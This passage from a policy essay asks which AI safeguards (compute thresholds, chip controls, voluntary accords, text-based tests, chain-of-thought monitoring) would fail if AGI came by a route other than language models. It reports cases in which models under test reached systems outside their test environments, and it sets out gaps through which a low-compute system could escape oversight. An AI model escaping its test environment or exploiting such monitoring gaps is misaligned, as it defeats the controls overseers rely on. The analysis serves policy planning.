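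They used a technique called cross-impact balances. Researchers list the main uncertainties and the possible outcomes of each, then score how strongly each outcome promotes or hinders the others. A computer checks every combination and keeps those in which each outcome fits the rest at least as well as its alternatives do. Ten uncertainties with three outcomes each give 59,049 combinations, far more than a group could compare by discussion.

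The technique's scores still come from people's judgement, a consistent future may be very unlikely, and the computer can't produce an outcome that nobody listed. The gaps in the IPCC's set are weaker evidence of harm than the pandemic or the power stations, because nobody has traced a particular loss to those gaps.

*Energy modellers should explore extremes more systematically in scenarios* (McCollum, Gambhir and colleagues, 2020) considers why modellers leave out unusual futures. It distinguishes sudden events such as a financial crash, long-term trends that move faster than expected, and outcomes that nobody considered. Many energy models advance in steps of five or ten years, which hides short shocks, and many assume perfect knowledge of the future, which rules out surprises. Modellers may also stay close to mainstream views for fear of failing peer review. Efforts to make models more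 realistic can exclude even more unusual futures, because people judge realism by what the world is like now.

McCollum and colleagues propose doing more of the work before running the model. They point to a 2018 study of very low energy demand, whose researchers began with a story about changing technology and habits, then used simple accounting to estimate demand in each sector before using an energy model to find the best supply. They recommend this approach for "wholly new" energy technologies, among other things. They also claim there is "no risk in trying", which is too generous because staff time has other uses, as Hammond told the British inquiry.

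### Shell before the oil shock

The oil company Shell is the usual example of scenarios that worked. Pierre Wack, who helped lead its scenario team, wrote in *Scenarios* (1985) that forecasts were reasonably reliable in the stable 1950s and 1960s but went wrong more often, and sometimes dramatically, from the early 1970s. Before the 1973 embargo, his group pictured the company floating down a river of oil. Calm stretches stood for trouble-free growth in production, and rapids for problems such as political limits on supply. The group saw the growing market power of a few producers, especially Saudi Arabia, as the main danger.

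According to Craig and colleagues, this made Shell's managers more alert to surprises and helped the company respond to the embargo. The team had not known when, or even whether, it would happen. Harvard Business Review (2013) says the planners had foreseen the decade's crises "to some extent", and that the practice was never really about prediction.

It is unclear how much the scenarios helped Shell. The favourable account by Craig and colleagues cites Wack's own articles, so it is not independent of his. Neither account compares Shell with a similar company that had no scenarios, and Shell may have coped well for other reasons. Shell also used scenarios to persuade outsiders, answering claims by oil-producing countries and the Club of Rome, a think tank, that oil was a limited resource, so it had a reason to advertise their success.

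If the favourable account is right, Shell gained a lot for little money. Its planners mainly had to get managers to take the possibility of an embargo seriously, so that the company could react sooner.

### What decides the cost

These cases suggest that the harm from omitting an event from a scenario depends on how much of the existing plan still works, how much warning people get, and how long they need to adapt. In a simple model, an omitted event would cause harm *H* each month if nobody had prepared. Existing plans prevent a share *k* of this harm, adaptation takes *A* months, and people get *W* months of warning. If people spend all the warning time adapting, the total harm is *H* × (1 − *k*) × (*A* − *W*), or zero if *W* is at least *A*.

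Suppose *H* is 10, *k* is 25 per cent, adaptation takes 12 months and people get 3 months of warning. The loss is 10 × 0.75 × 9, or 67.5. If half the protection carries over, the loss falls to 45. If *k* stays at 25 per cent but people get 9 months of warning, it falls to 22.5. The model is too simple for an epidemic, in which infections can double within days and an early delay does more damage than a later one.

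The UK did badly on all three. Much of the influenza plan was useless against Covid-19, only about twelve weeks passed between the first reported cases and the lockdown, and mass testing took longer than that to build. The UK also wasted a warning, since officials had rehearsed a coronavirus outbreak almost four years earlier. American electricity companies had years to respond after 1973, but power stations are large, long-lived investments. Cancelling orders limited the companies' losses because it stopped them from committing more money to power stations planned on the old forecast.

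A narrow set of scenarios does little harm if most preparations would also work in the omitted case. An AI regulator therefore needs to know which safeguards would still work on a different kind of system. Patrick Vallance, the British government's chief scientific adviser during the pandemic, told the inquiry that nobody can keep a specific response ready for every possibility, but that some general capabilities are useful across many of them. That is a good argument against writing dozens of detailed plans, but planners still need a few different scenarios to find out which capabilities are general. British officials described their influenza plan as "ready for flu, ready for anything", but had never tested it against a coronavirus pandemic.

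### How far the comparison goes

People remember failures better than successes, and governments rarely hold a public inquiry into a plan that worked. Suppose 100 organisations use narrow scenarios and 10 of them suffer for it. If researchers study 8 of those failures and only 2 of the 90 successes, 80 per cent of the studied cases are failures, although the true rate is 10 per cent. Energy forecasting has a similar problem. Koomey, Craig and colleagues complain in *Improving Long-Range Energy Modeling* (2003) that forecasters rarely look back at their own work.

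The 2009 swine flu pandemic was the kind the UK had planned for, and an official review called the response "proportionate and effective". The virus was mild, however, so this was an easy test of the UK's concentration on influenza. If the next pandemic had been severe influenza, critics might have blamed the government for preparing too little for it, and nobody would have asked for a coronavirus scenario.

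Hindsight also makes the missing scenario look more obvious than it was. Before 2020, planners could have named many diseases that might cause a pandemic, and preparing separately for each would have wasted money. Hallett warns that false alarms can cause disruption out of proportion to the disease, and that repeated ones make people less willing to believe the next warning.

Pandemic planners had better evidence than AI planners have. Officials put the chance of an influenza pandemic at 3 per cent a year because there had been three in the twentieth century, and SARS and MERS had already shown that new coronaviruses could kill. AGI has never been built, so nobody can estimate its probability from past frequency. The energy forecasts are a closer match to AI forecasts, because energy forecasters trusted a relationship that had held for decades. But they overestimated growth, whereas AI forecasters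 have recently tended to underestimate progress.

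## Which AI safeguards depend on the language-model route

Much of the UK's influenza plan failed against Covid-19, and some AI safeguards tied to language models could similarly fail on other kinds of AI systems. A rule may not apply to the new system, which is the main problem with compute thresholds, or it may require a check that doesn't work on that system, which is the problem with tests written for chatbots.

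### Compute thresholds

The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning models whose reach or failures could seriously affect public safety or society. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the law presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks, test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. These duties took effect in August 2025. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce them by evaluating models, restricting access to them and fining a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

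California's threshold is ten times higher, at 10²⁶ operations. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the state's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, in September 2025. According to the law firm Orrick's guide, *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a "frontier model" must be general in its output, adaptable to many tasks, and trained on a broad data set with more operations than that threshold. The total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so the threshold still works now that developers do much of their training after pretraining. Developers with annual revenues over $500 million must also publish a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, according to a summary by the legislation tracker BillTrack50.

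Neither threshold mentions language models, and a world model trained with 10²⁷ operations would exceed both. Other parts of the definitions suit language models better. An agent that learned entirely from its own experience in a simulation might not count as trained on "a broad data set". The EU's guidelines identify general-purpose models by whether they were trained with more than 10²³ operations and can generate language or turn text into images or video. The Commission chose these abilities partly because models that generate language tend to be more capable, according to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*. A world model that makes video from a written prompt has one of these abilities, but an agent whose only output is movement does not. The Commission can still treat such an agent as a general-purpose model if it performs a wide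 enough range of tasks.

The bigger difficulty is that compute is, as the Commission concedes, an "imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities", and it becomes a worse one as algorithms improve. If training becomes three times as efficient each year, as it recently has, a capability that takes 10²⁶ operations today will take 10²⁵ in just over two years. This matters little while the leading models keep growing, because they stay above the thresholds and the smaller models below mostly have capabilities that regulators have already examined. A new method could reduce the compute needed in a single step. If it needed a thousandth as much, a system as capable as a language model trained with 10²⁷ operations would take only 10²⁴. Regulators would then have no automatic authority over one of the most capable systems in the world.

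Political pressure could widen this gap. France and Germany pushed for a higher EU threshold to ease the burden on local firms (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*). By April 2026, tens of models were about to pass the existing threshold, and the Commission had not committed to updating it (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*). Raising the threshold makes sense for language models, because a small staff could then concentrate on the largest. It would also let an efficient rival to language models use more training compute without reaching the threshold.

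EU law partly remedies this by letting the Commission designate a model that falls below the threshold if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. The Commission can do so on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. California's definition has no such alternative, although the Legislature found in *California SB 53* (2025) that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, might one day pose catastrophic risks and require new legislation. Designation is the better arrangement, but someone has to notice the model first. The EU's evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

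### Chip controls and company promises

Export controls limit how much advanced computing power another country can buy. The United States began restricting sales of its most advanced AI chips to China in 2022 and has changed the rules several times since. Such controls would slow any route that needs many of these chips, probably including world models and large reinforcement-learning agents. They would do much less to stop a method that needs few chips, or one that runs on brain-like chips another country can make itself.

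AI could come to need few chips even if developers stay with language models. *Algorithmic Advancement in Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND report (Price, Alkire and Ahmadi, 2025), describes three possible futures. In the first, developers run short of data. In the second, they can make enough synthetic data, but their algorithms gain little from it. Small systems dominate in both. Ever-larger models remain important only in the third, where data and algorithms both improve. Events since the report look most like the third future. If small systems did come to dominate, chip controls could still limit how many copies a country ran, but would have little effect on whether it could train one.

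Other safeguards depend on who builds the system. On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI, which later statements list as SpaceX. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI in general. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of oversight for frontier models:

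1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work.
3. An external auditor checks them independently.
4. A committee of the company's board receives reports and makes sure that someone fixes the problems.

None of these layers requires a language model. If Google built a world model that reached AGI, an auditor could still examine Google's controls, though the auditor might need different expertise.

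But the accord is not legally binding, and it commits only the companies that signed. Microsoft and Amazon attended the event but did not sign, as Stan (2026) reports in *'This is a start'*. The six signatories have since agreed to form internal teams and hire auditors by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards in place a month later. They have not set a date for the auditors to finish, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*.

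Government testing in the United States also relies on agreements with particular companies. GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House* describes an agreement under which three companies let the Commerce Department evaluate early versions of their models before release. AMI Labs and Ineffable Intelligence, two of the best-funded startups pursuing other routes, are in neither group. They could join later, and a government would presumably ask them to if it saw them catching up.

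### Tests and monitoring

Written questions can't test a system that doesn't read. To find out whether a chatbot could help someone make a dangerous pathogen, evaluators can ask it for instructions and have a biologist judge the answer. A laboratory robot that had learned by trial and error couldn't give instructions, even if it could make the pathogen itself.

A hybrid system might use a language model to read questions and phrase replies for another component. Evaluators could then give the system the usual tests, but it might answer poorly only because the language model failed to put the other component's knowledge into words, so a dangerous system could look safe.

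Tests that set a task carry over better to systems other than language models. Any system that can operate a computer can try to repair a program or break into a practice network, and evaluators can score the result without knowing how the system works. ARC-AGI-3, which uses unfamiliar interactive environments, can test systems that don't understand language. These tests cost more to build than a list of questions, but evaluators learn more from them about language-model agents, so they would be worth having even if no other kind of system appeared.

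Monitoring a model by reading its chain of thought works only if the system reasons in words that people can follow, and a system built by another route may not.

### Safeguards that carry over

A report that an AI system broke into someone's computer is useful whatever kind of system did it. Mascellino notes that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI have all disclosed cases in which models under test reached systems outside their test environments. Isolating test computers better would also help contain a reinforcement-learning agent. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the European Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents in November.

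Liability, the duty to pay for harm one has caused, also depends little on technical design. A court can ask whether a company took reasonable care without deciding how intelligence works. Victims of an unfamiliar system might find it harder to prove what went wrong, and judges would have fewer industry standards for comparison. The larger weakness is that a small company may be unable to pay for a disaster, so the threat of a lawsuit may not make it more careful unless the law also requires insurance.

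Security measures carry over to other routes because every route produces something worth stealing. Guards, access controls and encryption protect a file of parameters whether it holds a language model or a brain emulation. They may not be enough if training is very cheap, because a thief who learned the method could train a new copy. The main secret would then be a few pages of notes and what the researchers know.

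Employees can also warn of danger in any kind of system. SB 53 extends whistleblower protections and sets up a way to report critical safety incidents, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

The laws requiring these safeguards often apply to fewer systems than the safeguards could cover. In the EU, the duty to report serious incidents applies only to models with systemic risk, meaning those that meet the 10²⁵ training-compute threshold or are designated as such. SB 53 also targets frontier models. Legislators could instead require anyone whose AI system causes a serious incident to report it, regardless of how much compute was used to train the system.

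| Safeguard | What it depends on | Would it work on another route? |
|---|---|---|
| EU systemic-risk rules | Over 10²⁵ training operations, or designation by the Commission | Yes for large training runs, otherwise only by designation |
| California's SB 53 | Over 10²⁶ operations, broad data and general ability | Large runs only, and perhaps not agents trained in simulation |
| Chip export controls | A need for many advanced chips | Only if the route uses those chips in large numbers |
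| White House accord | Voluntary promises by six companies | Only if a signatory builds the system |
| US testing before release | Agreements with particular companies | Only if one of them builds it, and the tests may need changing |
| Tests given in text | A system that reads and writes | Poorly, or not at all |
| Reading written reasoning | Reasoning in understandable words | Usually not |
| Tests that set a task | A system that can operate the test environment | Usually |
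| Incident reporting | Someone who notices the harm and reports it | Yes, though legal duties may not apply |
| Liability | Proof of fault and a company able to pay | Yes, but less reliably for small companies |
| Security | Protection of parameters, equipment and methods | Yes, though methods matter more if training is cheap |

These safeguards would struggle most with a learner that needs little compute and comes from a small group. On Cotra's figures, a human brain performs about 10²⁴ operations by the age of 32. Suppose thirty researchers find a method that learns as efficiently as a person. If each chip performs 10¹⁵ operations a second and runs at 40 per cent of capacity, a thousand chips could finish the training in about a month. The total of 10²⁴ operations is a tenth of the EU's systemic-risk threshold and a hundredth of California's. The group has signed no accord, and export controls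 are unlikely to stop it from getting a thousand chips. If its system learned by acting instead of reading, written tests would reveal little about it. The Commission could designate the model if the group offered it in Europe and somebody reported it, but otherwise the first warning might come from a victim. This case is unlikely, since Cotra gave a weight of only 5 per cent to her lifetime anchor, which assumed far more compute.

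### Defences of a narrow focus

Scott Alexander argued on his blog Astral Codex Ten in May 2026 that needing a new paradigm is no reason to expect AGI much later. He used Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something will probably last about as long again as it already has. In one common form, a paradigm that is *a* years old has an *a* ÷ (*a* + *t*) chance of lasting at least *t* more years. The transformer is nine years old, so the median wait for an equally important advance is nine years. The chance of waiting at least three years is 9 ÷ (9 + 3), or 75 per cent, which leaves a 25 per cent chance that the advance comes sooner. For an advance as important as modern deep learning, which Alexander dates to 2010, there is a 25 per cent chance within about five years, roughly the time enthusiasts expect language models to take to reach AGI.

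Alexander also expects a new paradigm to continue from wherever language models stop. He thinks leading laboratories won't risk a new method while scaling still works, but they already have many proposals. If scaling stalled, they would try these for a few confused months and then progress at much the same pace as before. On this view, a forecaster should extend the trend for language models even if they are not enough for AGI.

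The rule of thumb is crude, since its only input is the age of the current paradigm. It also gives a 10 per cent chance that the next equally important advance is more than 81 years away. Alexander replies that the wait should be shorter than the rule suggests, because the field now has many more researchers and will soon have AI systems doing research too. His argument works well against people who think AGI is generations away because it needs a paradigm that nobody has found yet.

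It is a much weaker reason to plan only for language models, because systems that arrive at the same time can have different builders, compute needs and safety properties. If Google switched its existing data centres to world models, the accord and the thresholds would still apply, but many written tests would not. If a startup reached AGI with a method it had developed for years, the accord wouldn't apply either. The successful method may already exist and get little attention because it can't yet do anything impressive.

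Alexander's figures could justify a scenario about a new paradigm. Suppose a new paradigm has a 25 per cent chance of arriving within three to five years and, if it arrives, an even chance of reaching AGI before language models do. The combined chance is 12.5 per cent, just enough for one scenario in a set of five. The even chance is a guess, and someone impressed by the latest language models would choose a lower number.

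Others expect language models to find their own successor. Even a slow, expensive system that was barely good enough at research might design a much better one within a year or two. The mathematics results of 2026 and Astra's work as a research intern make this plausible, although Epoch AI found that the leading models have weak judgement, which would seriously handicap them as inventors.

If this view is right, planners should give most of their attention to language models. The companies with the best models would probably build the successor too, so their promises would still be useful. But evaluators would have to test a system that no person had designed while progress was very fast, and they would need suitable tests before it arrived. A small outside group could also rent language models that are good at research to work on a rival method, which would make the low-compute case more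 likely.

The most practical defence of focusing on language models is that researchers have limited time. If AGI may be only a few years away, studying brain emulation takes time from studying systems that millions of people already use. An office with 36 evaluators can't study every proposal, and it would be foolish to divide them equally among seven routes.

### How much effort another route deserves

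A small calculation shows what scarcity implies. Suppose planners have a fixed amount of effort to divide between preparing for language models, which have an 80 per cent chance of reaching AGI first, and preparing for another route, which has 20 per cent. The harm they prevent on either route grows with the square root of the effort, so four times the effort prevents twice the harm. If the stakes are equal and the other route gets a share *x* of the effort, the expected benefit is

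0.8 × √(1 − *x*) + 0.2 × √*x*.

Effort is best divided so that a little more would do equal good on either route. This happens when each route's share is proportional to (chance × stakes)². If the stakes are equal, the other route, with a chance of 0.2 against 0.8 for language models, should therefore get 0.2² ÷ (0.8² + 0.2²), or about 6 per cent of the effort. If its stakes are double, perhaps because fewer existing safeguards would work, its share rises to 0.4² ÷ (0.8² + 0.4²), or 20 per cent. In an office of 36 people, these shares are about two and seven people.

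The calculation also gives some support to a narrow focus on language models. The best division of spending prevents only about 3 per cent more expected harm than spending everything on them with equal stakes, and about 12 per cent more with double stakes.

These figures assume that the two kinds of preparation don't overlap, that both start from nothing, and that the same effort achieves as much on either route. The square-root rule also makes the first hour of work extremely valuable, but in practice two people might be too few to learn an unfamiliar field. If returns diminished faster, growing only with the logarithm of effort, the other route would get 20 per cent of the effort even with equal stakes.

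The 6 per cent is also a share of everyone's combined effort. If a thousand people worked on preparedness and all of them studied language models, about 59 should move to the other route, so a single office of 36 could reasonably spend all its time on that route. Most offices have legal duties that rule this out, but a research funder could support the neglected work.

The two kinds of preparation overlap a great deal. Incident reporting, secure laboratories and tests that set a task help on both routes, so planners don't have to count them against the 6 per cent. Sarma and colleagues add that planning for harder scenarios often produces tools that also work in easier ones. Fairly little work needs its own budget. It includes tests for systems that don't use language, a procedure for regulating capable models below the compute thresholds, and someone to follow the rival methods.

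### What a broader scenario set would contain

A broader set of scenarios would vary whether the leading systems get most of their competence from a pretrained language model. Combining this with strong or weak AI capability gives four scenarios. A planner could drop the one in which another route produces only weak AI, since it would change little. The route should vary separately from the pace of progress, so that a new route doesn't automatically mean a later date.

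The set should also vary how much compute the leading systems need, because many of the safeguards depend more on compute than on the technical method. Under present rules, a world model trained in an enormous data centre would be easier to regulate than a very efficient language model trained in a rented office.

At least one full scenario should follow another route to AGI. The most likely candidate may be a world model from a large company, but most of the rules would still apply, so planners would learn little. The small group with the efficient learner would test the safeguards much harder, but officials might dismiss it as far-fetched. A reasonable compromise is a well-funded startup outside the accord, whose agent learns mostly by acting and needs slightly less than 10²⁵ operations. The writers would have to decide who first notices the agent, which regulator has authority over it,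 what tests that regulator can run, and how soon others copy the method. An end date of about 2035 would leave enough time for these events.

The new story could replace one of GO-Science's five scenarios, since several of them differ mainly in how fast AI advances and how widely people use it. Planners would lose some detail about the speed of progress, which would be a real loss for a department concerned mainly with jobs.

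Finally, planners need signs that would tell them to change their plans. Sarma and colleagues recommend triggers that anyone can observe, such as AI systems completing software projects that take several weeks, or automating more than half of AI research. These are useful signs of speed, but language models could set off both without any change of route. Different signs would point to a rival:

| Sign | What it might mean | First response |
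|---|---|---|
| A rival method keeps improving predictably through several tenfold increases in compute | It has a scaling law of its own | Estimate when it could match language models |
| A system without a pretrained language model masters unfamiliar tasks after little training | Advanced AI may need much less compute | Test the system and consider designating it |
| A leading developer moves much of its training compute to a different design | Insiders expect more from the new method | Ask the developer how the design works |
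| Language models stop improving despite more compute and better data | Developers will soon try alternatives | Review the main proposals and prepare tests |

Regulators already have ways to look for some of these signs. The EU's AI Office can ask developers of general-purpose models for documents on architecture and training. In November, according to Uuk, the office gave its advisory forum a review of technological developments that covered capabilities, incidents and the automation of AI research. The office could add a few pages on rival methods to that review with little extra work. Developers' documents cover only models offered in Europe, so someone would also have to read the research papers and talk to small laboratories. Sarma and colleagues warn that yearly reviews will be too slow if transformative AI arrives in the late 2020s. A short check every three months would be more useful,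 with a full revision of the scenarios only when independent testers had confirmed one of the signs.
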